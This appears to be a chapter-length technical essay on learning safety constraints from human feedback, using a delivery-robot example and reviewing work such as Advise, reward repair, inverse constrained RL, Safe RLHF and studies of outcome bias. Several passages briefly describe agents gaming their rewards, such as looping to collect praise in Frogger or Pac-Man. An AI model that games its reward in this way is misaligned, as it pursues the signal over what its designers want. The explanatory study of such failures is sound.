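### Three ways to use an objection

Suppose a person presses a "wrong" button when the robot steps onto the ledge. The traditional approach turns this into extra reward, say −1 for that step. At γ = 0.99 the ledge's value drops from 0.859 to −0.131, and the robot takes the street. The person didn't have to put a number on how bad a fall is, but the designer has to choose one for the objection, and −1 is arbitrary. With −0.03 the ledge would still have a higher value than the street, and with −0.05 it would have a lower one.

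Rewards for praise are also rarely potential-based, so an agent may go in circles to collect them. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) reports such loops in the arcade game Frogger whenever praise was worth more than 1 point. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost came near.

A second approach leaves the reward unchanged and biases the choice of action. The agent learns the value of each action from the task reward, then adds B × H to that value when choosing, where H is the feedback for the action and B is the weight given to that feedback. In one version, called action biasing, B rises by 1 with each comment and falls by 0.001 at each step without one.

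With a single objection, H is −1 and B starts at 1, so the ledge scores −0.141 and the robot takes the street. After 959 steps without further comment (about 48 deliveries at 20 steps each), B has fallen to 0.041. The robot then goes back to the ledge, even though the danger is the same and the person hasn't changed their mind.

Phasing out the influence of human judgements makes sense when they only help the agent find behaviour that the reward already favours. If the reward omits the designer's preference for safety over speed, phasing them out removes the agent's only information about that preference.

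The third approach treats the objection as a label on the policy, meaning evidence that this action is wrong in this state. The designer doesn't have to convert the objection into reward, and its influence doesn't fade.

### How Advise combines labels with experience

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, works this way. It assumes that the person knows the right action but that each label reaches the agent correctly only with probability C. For every action in every state, the agent counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones. If the difference is Δ, the chance that the action is right is

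C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

This is Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 50%. With C = 0.8, one net approval raises the chance to 80%, one net objection lowers it to 20%, and three net objections lower it to 1.5%.

The formula looks at each action separately, so an objection to the ledge says nothing about the street. Griffith and colleagues go on to assume that the person has only one right action in mind. An objection to one action then counts in favour of the others, and the weight of action a becomes

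C^(Δ of a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

After rescaling so that they add up to 1, these weights form the feedback policy.

The agent also forms a policy from experience using Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action instead of a single estimate. The agent repeatedly draws one value for each action from these distributions. It estimates the chance that an action is best under the task reward as the fraction of draws in which that action has the highest value.

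Finally, Advise multiplies the two policies together, action by action, and rescales the result. The agent chooses its next action with the resulting probabilities.

### A confident agent and a worried person

Suppose the robot has crossed the ledge often enough to be 99% sure that this route earns more reward, but a person objects to it. The person's labels are 80% reliable, so if only one route can be right, each objection not cancelled by an approval divides the odds in favour of the ledge by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

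| Net objections | Chance of taking the ledge, one right action | Chance of taking the ledge, several may be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 96% | 98% |
| 2 | 86% | 92% |
| 3 | 61% | 75% |
| 4 | 28% | 44% |
| 5 | 9% | 16% |

If the assumed reliability C is 0.7, the person needs six net objections to bring the ledge below 50%, and if it is 0.55 they need 23. At C = 1, a single objection rules out the ledge permanently, even if the person pressed the wrong button.

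The robot's 99% is its confidence that the ledge earns more than the street, even if only slightly more. Here the ledge is worth only about 5% more. The robot's confidence grows with more crossings, and by a rough calculation it needs about 125 to be 99% sure and about 320 to be 99.99% sure. At 99.99%, four objections would leave the ledge at 97.5%, and the person would need seven to bring it below half.

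If a person objects four times and then stops watching, their objections are eventually outweighed, but someone who keeps watching can easily prevent this with three more objections over some 200 crossings. Griffith and colleagues mention that people tend to give less feedback over time.

A more basic difficulty is that Advise multiplies probabilities, which is the right way to combine two independent sources of evidence about the same question, but here the robot and the person are answering different questions. The robot learns from experience which route earns more under the goal-only reward, while the person judges which route is better once broken robots and injured passers-by count, and both are correct. Advise treats their disagreement as a sign that one of them is mistaken, and follows whichever is more confident. When the reward lacks a preference that the person has, the robot's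 confidence about the reward shouldn't count against the person's judgement at all.

### What the game experiments measured

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with other methods on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. Their teacher was a program with access to the best action in every state. The table gives the total reward over 300 games, on a scale where 0 is no better than learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible. Control sharing, another method with fading influence, sometimes selects the action using only the feedback.

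| Use of feedback | Pac-Man, perfect labels | Frogger, perfect labels | Pac-Man, moderate labels | Frogger, moderate labels | Pac-Man, unreliable labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −2.87 |
| Extra reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.47 |

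Perfect labels were always correct and followed every action. Moderate labels followed half the actions and were 80% correct, while unreliable ones followed every action and were 55% correct. Advise did best with perfect labels, and it did almost no harm when the labels were nearly worthless, because it had accurate information about their reliability. The researchers tuned the other methods for perfect labels and kept those settings throughout, which put these methods at a disadvantage in the harder conditions.

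In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, but the three other methods made almost no difference. Their influence faded on a schedule suited to the smaller game, before the agent had learned enough to benefit.

These experiments measured how much faster an agent learns when someone tells it what it would have learned from the reward anyway. They didn't test whether human judgements can teach a preference that the reward leaves out. Both games already gave 500 points for winning and subtracted 500 for dying, so the reward already discouraged the dangers the teacher would warn about. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers even subtracted 10 points from the ones their teacher didn't favour.

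*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". On the first board, agents averaged 426 points over 1,000 games without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers. On the second board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher marked every departure from a single winning strategy as wrong, whereas people recognised several ways to win.

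That result is encouraging for the label approach, but the agents again lost 500 points for dying, and all of them would eventually have learned the boards without help.

The study's volunteers also gave no label about 30% of the time, and agents learned faster if they treated silence as approval. This held even when the researchers had told the volunteers that Pac-Man would treat silence as criticism. Treating silence as approval helped partly because the recorded play was better than random. If the delivery robot used the same rule and a person objected to one in three crossings of the ledge, the two silent crossings would outweigh the objection, and crossing the ledge would count as approved overall.

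### Learning a reward from comparisons

Instead of commenting on actions, a person can compare two recorded runs, and an algorithm can learn a reward function from many such choices. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers run A to run B is

1 / (1 + e^−[R(A) − R(B)])

where R is the total reward of a run. If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward function until it makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

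This works well for the bicycle because the robot scrapes it on every trip through the alley, so every recording of the alley shows the damage. If people prefer the street in 80% of comparisons, the learned reward is 1.39 higher for the street than for the alley, and the robot takes the street. Nobody had to think of the bicycle in advance or choose a penalty for scraping it.

Rare falls are harder to prevent with human judgements. Suppose people compare three kinds of run: a safe ledge crossing, a street walk and a fall. They prefer the safe crossing to the walk 60% of the time, because the crossing is quicker, so the model scores the crossing 0.41 higher. They prefer the walk to a fall 99% of the time, so the model scores the walk 4.6 higher than the fall. A robot trained on these scores would accept up to an 8.1% chance of a fall to use the short route. If people preferred the walk to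 a fall 99.9% of the time, the robot would still accept up to 5.5% and cross the ledge.

For the learned reward to give a 5% tolerance, people would have to prefer a fall to a street walk about once in 2,200 comparisons. For a 0.1% tolerance, they would have to do so too rarely for any study to observe. The model estimates how strongly people prefer one outcome to another from how often they contradict themselves, and almost nobody contradicts themselves about a broken robot. If everyone always prefers the street to a fall, the estimated reward gap between the two keeps growing until some training setting stops it, and that setting then determines how much risk the robot takes.

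### Repairing a hand-written reward

A designer who already has a sound measure of delivery doesn't need to learn the whole reward from comparisons. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's reward and learn only a correction, g, which they add to it at each step.

Preference-Based Reward Repair first trains an agent on the current reward. It then pairs the agent's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an older controller, and people say which run in each pair is better. The algorithm fits g to these answers with the Bradley-Terry model, trains the agent again on the repaired reward, and repeats the cycle.

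Two extra terms in the fitting keep the correction, g, small. Where the designer's reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the first term pushes g towards zero on both. Where it ranks them wrongly, the algorithm could fix the order by raising the better run's reward or lowering the worse run's. The second term pushes g towards zero on the better run, so the algorithm mostly lowers the worse run's reward. This suits designer's rewards that score bad behaviour too highly. Both terms weaken over time in case the designer's reward has some other fault.

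The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, the reward for setting pandemic restrictions left out their political downsides, so the agent kept strict lockdowns even when few people were infected. In another, an agent giving insulin to diabetes patients saved money but worsened their health. These tests resemble the ledge example more than the arcade games do, because the original reward omitted something that mattered or gave it the wrong weight.

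After two rounds of repair, the new method clearly beat every alternative on three tasks and matched the best on the fourth, a motorway traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives on every task, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. It also beat the reference policy on every task, and it still worked when the reference policy was randomly initialised. Without the two extra terms, results were worse and less stable. On the insulin task, however, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse.

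A program supplied all the preferences by calculating each run's true reward and choosing between runs with some random error. The results therefore show what the method can do when judges consistently apply the full objective, including harms. They do not show whether people watching recordings would make the same choices.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy takes the street, and a rater prefers whichever run turned out better. The rater picks the ledge run in the 95% of pairs where it arrives safely and sooner, and the street run in the 5% where the ledge run ends in a fall. With discounting, the goal-only reward ranks every pair the same way as the rater, so the method has no ranking to correct. The rater's choices might still widen the reward gaps between a safe ledge crossing, a street walk and a fall, but they don't indicate by how much.

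A rater who thinks taking the ledge was a bad idea, even when the robot got across, would give the method the judgements it needs. The goal-only reward would rank most pairs of behaviours wrongly, and correcting it would lower the reward for taking the ledge.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill prove that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy, given unlimited data and raters who consistently judge the quality of decisions. If the reference policy takes the street, this is the guarantee the designer wants. They acknowledge that the assumption about raters is strong, because it is unclear whether people judge whole runs this way.

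### Judging the decision or the result

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, distinguish these two kinds of judgement. The usual model assumes that people prefer the run with the higher total reward, so it can favour a lucky mistake, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. Their alternative uses regret, which measures how much expected reward an action gives up compared with the best available action:

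regret = value of the best action − value of the chosen action

For a whole run, the model adds up the regret of every action.

Suppose the designer's true reward includes a penalty of 19 for a fall. The ledge, with its 5% risk of a fall, then has an expected value of 0.904 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 19) = 0, while the street is worth 0.818. A safe crossing of the ledge still has a higher total reward (0.904) than a walk along the street (0.818). But choosing the ledge has a regret of 0.818 whether or not the robot falls, while choosing the street has a regret of 0.

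The difference also matters when people see only short clips. In one of the paper's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, yet most people would probably prefer the second. A nine-step clip of the delivery robot on the ledge never shows a fall, because falls happen on the tenth step.

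In the study, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and it led to better policies. But the task was deterministic, so the result doesn't show how people judge a risk that turned out well.

Labels on decisions can mislead an algorithm that assumes people are judging results. It learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats this as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The delivery robot would learn a penalty for stepping onto the ledge, so it would keep avoiding that route even after someone made it safe by fitting a handrail. A penalty for falling would matter less as falls became rarer. The labels in Advise have the same drawback as other labels on decisions.

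### Why watching runs can mislead

Raters who don't know the odds of a fall have to learn them from what they see. About 60% of raters who each watch ten ledge crossings will see no fall. Even after 20 crossings, 36% will have seen only quick deliveries. They could reasonably conclude that the ledge is fairly safe and that taking the street wastes time.

Psychologists have found that the result of a decision influences how people judge it, even when they know the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all pairs of cases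 that differed only in the result, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. They ruled this out by stating all the odds, so the students had nothing more to learn from the result.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Participants had to answer a question about the 8% death rate correctly before giving a rating. The physician's decision still scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Among the 44 people who said the result shouldn't count, the averages were 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. In a separate experiment, *Differences in decisions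 affected by cognitive biases*, 409 participants also rated decisions higher on average when the results were good (4.79) than when they were bad (3.04).

If people judged the robot as they judged the physician, they would give a safe crossing 1.81 and a fall 0.45. The average rating for the ledge would be 1.74, hardly lower than for a ledge with no risk. An algorithm that averages ratings would therefore learn very little about the danger. The exact figures wouldn't carry over from surgery to parcel delivery, but any bias of this kind would give a similar result, because 95% of the ratings follow a success.

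### Showing the odds and asking about the policy

A designer could try to get better answers by changing the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who compared paths for a delivery vehicle on a grid. In one version, tunnels carried the vehicle to a random exit, so a good decision could end badly. Some participants answered "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question didn't bring answers significantly closer to the regret model, with 61.2% agreement compared with 65.9% for the first. With only ten people per group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

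Showing people the relevant quantity worked better. In a version without randomness, the researchers displayed each path's regret next to it, and agreement with the regret model rose from 55.9% to 75.8%. They describe this as a proof of concept, because calculating regret requires the true reward, which the comparisons are supposed to reveal. By contrast, an engineer can estimate the chance of a fall from trials or a simulator without knowing anything about the rater's preferences, and can show it next to each run.

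The heart operation experiment suggests that this won't be enough if the rater also sees how the run ended. The designer could stop the recording before the last step and show the estimated risk instead of the result. This would remove the information that biases the judgement, but neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a group that saw no result, so their studies don't measure how much it would help.

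The designer can also drop recordings and ask about the policy itself, for example whether the robot should use a ledge where it falls on one trip in 20. If the person says no, the designer can halve the risk in the next question, and if they say yes, the designer can raise it. Starting from a range of 0 to 10%, seven such answers narrow the person's risk tolerance to within a tenth of a percentage point. The formula then gives the fall penalty without the person having to name a number.

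People may overreact to small risks when they see them stated, however. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, model this with prospect theory, a description of how people choose between gambles. In this model, people feel losses more strongly than gains and treat a probability p as if it were

exp(−(−ln p)^a)

With a = 0.61, a value based on measurements of human choices, people treat a 5% chance as about 14%, and a 0.1% chance as about 4%. An algorithm that assumes people use the stated probabilities will attribute this extra caution to the reward, overestimating the harm of a fall about threefold from answers about a 5% risk and almost fortyfold from answers about a 0.1% risk.

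Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, where each action could have many results. Simulated users compared actions by their whole spread of results instead of by single runs. When the users weighted risks as prospect theory predicts, an algorithm that allowed for this learned a better reward than one that assumed users compared average results. The simpler algorithm did better when users did compare averages. The researchers have not yet tested the method on people.

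The designer can decide whether to correct for such caution. Some of it may come from people misreading small numbers, and some may be a real wish to avoid disaster that a simple average leaves out. Either way, a penalty calculated from answers about one level of risk may be badly wrong at another, so the designer should ask about risks close to those the robot will face.

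## Learning the missing constraint from people

People's judgments of a whole trip combine how quickly the robot arrived with how much danger it was in. The delivery robot's designer already has a good measure of arrival, so the designer only needs to learn from people what the robot must not do and add that as a constraint alongside the goal-only reward.

The known reward also helps to interpret what people do. If someone who wants the parcel delivered quickly takes ten more steps than necessary, something else probably matters to them too.

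### Inferring a constraint from a detour

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a cartoon. An agent earns more reward the faster it reaches a goal, and the lower of two bridges is the shorter way. A lion sits on that bridge in the real world but not in the simulator, so an agent trained in the simulator would walk into it. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge, which is a mistake if judged by the reward alone. A learner that trusts the expert can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits, even without knowing why.

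To turn this into a calculation, the method assumes that the expert chooses a permitted run with probability

e^(β · return of the run) / Z

and never chooses a forbidden one. Z is the sum of e^(β · return) over all permitted runs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how reliably the expert picks runs with high returns. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very large β the expert almost always picks the best permitted run.

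Suppose an expert walks the delivery robot along the street. A safe ledge crossing returns 0.904 and the street returns 0.818. With β = 10, an expert free to use either route would take the street 30% of the time, and one who had to avoid the ledge would always take the street. A single street walk is therefore 3.4 times as probable with the constraint as without it, and four street walks are about 130 times as probable. With β = 1, the expert cares much less about speed, and four street walks are only 19 times as probable.

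Forbidding a run that the expert never used always raises this likelihood, because it makes Z smaller and changes nothing else. Suppose there is also a harmless 25-step route through a park, which the expert avoids only because it is slow. With β = 10, forbidding the ledge multiplies the probability of each street walk by 2.4, and forbidding the park as well multiplies it by another 1.7.

An earlier method by Scobee and Sastry (2020) therefore looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. It starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. It would find the ledge first, but it has to stop before it forbids the park. It also needs all the transition probabilities and has to go through every state and action.

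Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network that gives every action in every state a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Training alternates between two steps. First, the agent learns a policy that maximises the task reward but is allowed almost no forbidden actions, a limit enforced with an adjustable penalty like the one described in "Setting safety apart from the reward". Then the algorithm compares the policy's runs with the expert's, raising the scores of actions the expert takes and lowering the scores of actions the policy takes. An extra term pushes all scores towards 1, so an action stays permitted unless the demonstrations give enough reason to forbid it.

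In the two-route example, the first policy crosses the ledge and the expert doesn't, so the scores on the ledge fall. The next policy takes the street, as the expert does, so the two adjustments cancel out.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, an agent on a track earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a gold tile. Without a constraint, it stepped back and forth on one tile, like the boat that circled in its lagoon. In the other two, walking robots earned reward for covering distance and could move backwards more easily, but the hidden constraint allowed this only up to a certain line. In all three tasks, the method and a variant of a well-known imitation method matched the expert's performance. A plain classifier trained to tell the expert's runs from the agent's did much worse.

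### What a detour leaves open

The expert may have taken the street for some other reason, such as a fear of heights or a letter to post on the way. The method can't account for such reasons and would still forbid the ledge. It also assumes that the expert was following the task reward. An expert who doesn't mind ten extra steps might take each route half the time, and would then have a 1 in 16 chance of taking the street four times in a row. A learner that wrongly assumed β = 10 would overestimate the strength of this evidence about eightfold.

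Demonstrations contain almost no evidence of hazards that nobody has a reason to approach. Suppose a canal path to the door takes 200 steps and often floods. An expert in a hurry would avoid it even in dry weather, so the demonstrations look the same whether or not the path is dangerous. The missing information matters only when roadworks close the street, because the robot can't use the ledge and the canal path is the only route left.

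Even when the expert avoids a real danger, several constraints can explain the same walks. Forbidding any one of the ledge's ten steps is enough to block the route. If the learner forbids only the first step, a robot that later starts from a window halfway along the ledge could still take the dangerous last step. Broader rules, such as "keep off narrow surfaces" or "stay on the pavement", fit the demonstrations just as well, but they would stop the robot from using a safe footbridge on its way to another customer.

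Anwar and colleagues applied constraints learned from one walking robot to two other robots, a simple point-shaped one and a walker with two disabled legs. With the constraints from the main method, both performed as well as an expert. With those from the plain classifier and the imitation variant, they broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint. The researchers conclude that these two methods forbade too much. The imitation variant had looked as good as the main method on the original robot, so a learned constraint needs testing on a new task before anyone relies on it.

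The method's formula for the expert's choices holds only when the result of every action is certain, which isn't true of an action that sometimes ends in a fall. The method also learns only absolute prohibitions, so it would keep the robot off the ledge even if the chance of a fall dropped from 5% to one in a million.

### Labelling runs as safe or unsafe

A person who can't steer the robot can still watch it and point out what was unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a training method that uses such labels. The designer supplies the task reward and the budget for unsafe steps. Between rounds of training, a program cuts some of the agent's runs into segments, and an evaluator watches them and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe moment.

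When a 500-step segment is labelled unsafe, the label doesn't show which steps were unsafe. The exact likelihood multiplies 500 probabilities together, and the product gets so close to zero that training becomes unstable. The researchers instead give every step the label of its segment, and count a kind of step as unsafe if more than half of its labels are unsafe. When the labels are accurate, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so the learner always recognises it once it has enough data. The remaining errors make the agent too cautious, because the learner can classify safe steps as unsafe if they often occur alongside unsafe ones.

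Suppose the evaluator labels whole trips by the delivery robot and marks only those with a fall as unsafe. Then the steps along the ledge get safe labels 95% of the time and stay permitted, while the state at the foot of the ledge gets only unsafe labels. The robot can measure how often it ends up there and check whether that exceeds the designer's budget.

If an evaluator marks every ledge crossing as unsafe, the algorithm would forbid the whole ledge. These labels can also affect the street route. If both routes begin with the same step out of the depot and 60% of the labelled runs use the ledge, the algorithm will count that shared step as unsafe until it has seen more trips along the street.

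To save effort, the program shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. Such runs become rarer as training goes on. The table gives some results.

| Task | Runs shown | Labels per run | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer, must not pass a line | 647 | 1 | Unsafe on 0.01% of steps |
| Point robot, must stay between two lines | 890 | 1 | Unsafe on 1.9% of steps |
| Car, must stay between two lines | 1,063 | 1 | Unsafe on 0.54% of steps |
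| Half-cheetah, must keep to a speed limit | 4,113 | 1 | Unsafe on 0.06% of steps |
| Point robot, must avoid obstacles | 7,892 | 1,000 | Cost of 35.1, limit 40 |
| Car, must avoid obstacles | 3,867 | 1,000 | Cost of 41.3, limit 40 |

A rival method that received a label for every run was unsafe on 59.4% of steps in the half-cheetah task.

A person could label a few thousand whole runs, though it would be a lot of work. But in the obstacle tasks, the robot touches obstacles so briefly that the method needed a label for every step. For the point robot, that meant almost eight million labels, or three months of work at one label per second without a break. A program that knew the true costs supplied all the labels, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real people would be less consistent.

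They also describe a feedback loop. If the learned constraint underestimates the danger of a place, the agent goes there and receives labels that correct the mistake. But the agent stays away from places whose danger the constraint overestimates, so it never collects the evidence that would clear them. After a few unlucky labels, the delivery robot might avoid the ledge forever. Overestimates are harder to correct in a simulator, but on a real ledge the robot has to fall to correct an underestimate.

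### Stopping the robot

A supervisor can also interrupt a run before anything goes wrong. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, say that every real-world application must have some way for a person to intervene. They describe a strict version in which a person takes over whenever the agent is about to break a constraint. If the person always reacts correctly, the agent never breaks one, even during training. In complex environments, though, this takes too much human attention to be practical. Some researchers therefore train a model to intervene in the person's place, but then safety depends on how reliable the model is.

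Under a goal-only reward, stopping a run also affects what the agent learns, because a stopped run earns 0. If a supervisor stops a share s of the ledge crossings, the ledge is worth (1 − s) × 0.859, which is less than the street's 0.818 once s passes 4.8%. A supervisor who stopped one crossing in 20 would therefore teach the robot to take the street, although the robot would still face the full risk of falling on the other 19. If she stopped 19 crossings in 20, the robot would fall on 0.25% of its attempts.

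The lesson lasts only while she supervises the robot. If she leaves and the robot keeps learning, an occasional exploratory crossing will show that the ledge is worth 0.859 again. An algorithm avoids this problem if it records her stops as evidence of a constraint and leaves the return unchanged. But it then has to infer what each stop refers to, because a cautious supervisor may press the button at the start of the ledge and a relaxed one just before the last step.

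### Pushing it in a safer direction

By correcting the robot, a person also shows it which way to go. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use only the direction of each push, so a gentle push to the left counts the same as a hard one. Their robot plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again. The robot is given its task, but the safety limit in its planner is a formula with unknown weights.

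The algorithm starts with a range of possible values for each weight. A correction rules out the combinations for which the push would have made the robot's plan worse. The robot then picks a central point among the remaining combinations and continues. Each correction removes at least a fixed share of the remaining combinations (half when there are two weights), so the researchers can calculate in advance how many corrections successful learning would take at most. If the estimate ends up at the edge of the starting range, the formula or the range probably can't express what the person wants, and the program reports a failure.

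Unlike the other experiments here, this one used real people. Fifteen participants taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated robot arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both games, and successful trials took an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. Success with the drone meant getting it through the gate six times in a row without a collision. The same people then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They succeeded in 84% of trials and needed about seven corrections. The robots could still hit things while learning. When this happened in the games, the participant pressed a key to start again.

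Most failures came from wrong corrections, such as pushing the drone up when it needed to go down. A wrong push can permanently rule out the right weights.

The drone's learned limit matched the gate's upper edge well but missed the lower edge entirely. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone always approached the upper edge, and people corrected it there. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate. They suggest training on more varied targets, so that people have a reason to correct the robot along the whole boundary.

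They also compared their method with one adapted from research on stop signals, which assumes that people intervene close to the limit. In simulation, the adapted method learned the wrong limit when the interventions came early, while the directional method, which learns from the direction of a push, remained accurate.

### Comparing runs for safety

People can also compare two runs and say which was safer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a constraint from such comparisons and a safe or unsafe label for each run. The designer supplies the task reward, so nobody has to compare the runs for speed.

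The researchers argue that the usual Bradley-Terry model of comparisons underestimates danger here because it learns the order of the runs well but not how far apart they are. Real safety costs are often very uneven, since a robot that hits one obstacle tends to get into further trouble. Suppose nine runs have a cost of 10 each and the tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, above a limit of 20. A model that ranks the runs correctly but gives the worst one a cost of only 30 produces an average of 12, so the policy wrongly passes.

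The remedy is to train the model to give every unsafe run a cost well above the limit instead of just above it. A large margin makes the agent too cautious, so the algorithm adjusts the margin during training by comparing the share of runs that the model classifies as unsafe with the share that people labelled unsafe.

| Task and cost limit | True costs known | New method | Standard comparison model | Labels on segments |
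| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target, 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push a block, 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Press buttons, 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

The last column shows Chirra and colleagues' method, which kept costs low but performed poorly. On the first task it earned a return of 5.8, compared with 23.4 for the new method. In Chirra and colleagues' tests on a similar task, with a looser limit and a label for every step, it earned 24.7. The difference probably comes mainly from labelling longer segments, as Li and colleagues suggest. Their own method assumes that people never make mistakes.

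The new method seems less suited to a single rare harm. It learns negative costs for safe runs and positive costs for unsafe ones, then allows any policy whose average cost is at most zero. If a safe trip has a cost of −1 and a fall a cost of +1, the robot may fall on half its trips. To limit falls to 1%, the model would have to give a fall a cost of 99, and neither the comparisons nor the labels contain that number. Adjusting the margin wouldn't help, because the model already classifies every fall as unsafe and so predicts the right share of unsafe runs.

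### Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately

Sometimes the designer has no task reward either, and has to learn both the goal and the limit from people. In Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for training language models, people compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also label individual answers as harmful or harmless. One model learns to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The language model is then trained to maximise the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the harm score.

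Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep these three judgements but do without the two models. They show each pair of runs to many evaluators and convert the share who prefer one run into a difference in value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, if 73% prefer one run, its value is higher by 1. The share who call a single run harmless similarly indicates how far it is from the limit. The algorithm uses the comparisons to improve the policy and the harmlessness labels to adjust how heavily it penalizes harm. If all the evaluators agreed, the difference would be infinite, so the algorithm caps it.

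The researchers prove that the average policy over training approaches the best permitted one as the number of updates, the number of evaluators and the length of the runs increase. This takes many judgements. In their test problem, with 10 states and four actions, the faster of their two algorithms compares 40 pairs of runs for every update. With 64 evaluators, that is more than 5,000 judgements per update. The slower algorithm can use a single pair, or 192 judgements, but needs many more updates. All the evaluators were simulated. Increasing their number from 64 to 256 barely improved the faster algorithm's results.

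### When people want different things

Many comparison datasets record only which run someone preferred, without separate judgments of task performance and safety. The people who made the comparisons may also have had different goals. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, point out that inverse constrained reinforcement learning and Safe RLHF both need task and safety kept apart, either through a known task reward or through different kinds of labels. They try to infer the safety rules that everyone in a crowd shares from preferences that don't separate the two.

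The obvious approach is to learn one reward from all the comparisons and add it to the reward for a new task, but the learned reward reflects people's goals as well as their dislike of danger. If everyone dislikes danger strongly enough, it ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. However, Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the learned reward ranks all runs exactly as that group would. If most of the comparisons came from customers on the north side of town, for example, the learned reward would keep the robot off ledges but also pull it north when it had a parcel for the south.

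Their alternative learns several behaviours instead of a single reward. An algorithm sorts the comparisons into groups that seem to share a goal and learns a policy for each group. For a new task, another policy switches between these behaviours and maximises only the task reward. Since each behaviour avoids what the people who made its comparisons considered unsafe, combining the behaviours should mostly be safe too.

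On six simulated tasks, two versions of this method reduced average safety costs to 2% and 3% of those of an agent trained only on the task reward. They earned 92% and 93% as much task reward as a method that knew the true safety rules. Adding a single learned reward with equal weight reduced safety costs to 5% and earned 82% as much task reward. Using comparisons that were only about safety reduced safety costs to 1% and earned 104% as much task reward, so asking about safety separately is worthwhile where possible.

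The method also worked well when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. Random errors in the comparisons made it less safe but hardly affected its task reward, so a designer who looked only at deliveries wouldn't notice the problem. The crowd was again simulated, and all its members agreed about safety, though real customers might disagree about the ledge.

### What each signal costs on the two routes

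The table applies each signal to the delivery robot. The number of demonstrations assumes β = 10, and the number of labelled crossings gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

| Signal | Effort | What the robot can learn | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | About four walks along the street | The ledge is off limits | The reason, and which step is dangerous |
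| Labels on whole runs | 59 ledge crossings | A fall is a harm | How many falls are acceptable |
| Stop signals | Someone watching every trip | A person objects to the ledge | Which part of it they object to |
| Corrections | A few pushes where the routes divide | The street is the safer direction | Dangers on routes it hasn't tried |
| Safety comparisons with labels | Many pairs of runs, including some falls | A fall is worse than a slow trip | How many falls are acceptable |
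| Mixed comparisons from a crowd | Many pairs from people with different goals | Which harms everyone avoids | Objections that only some people have |

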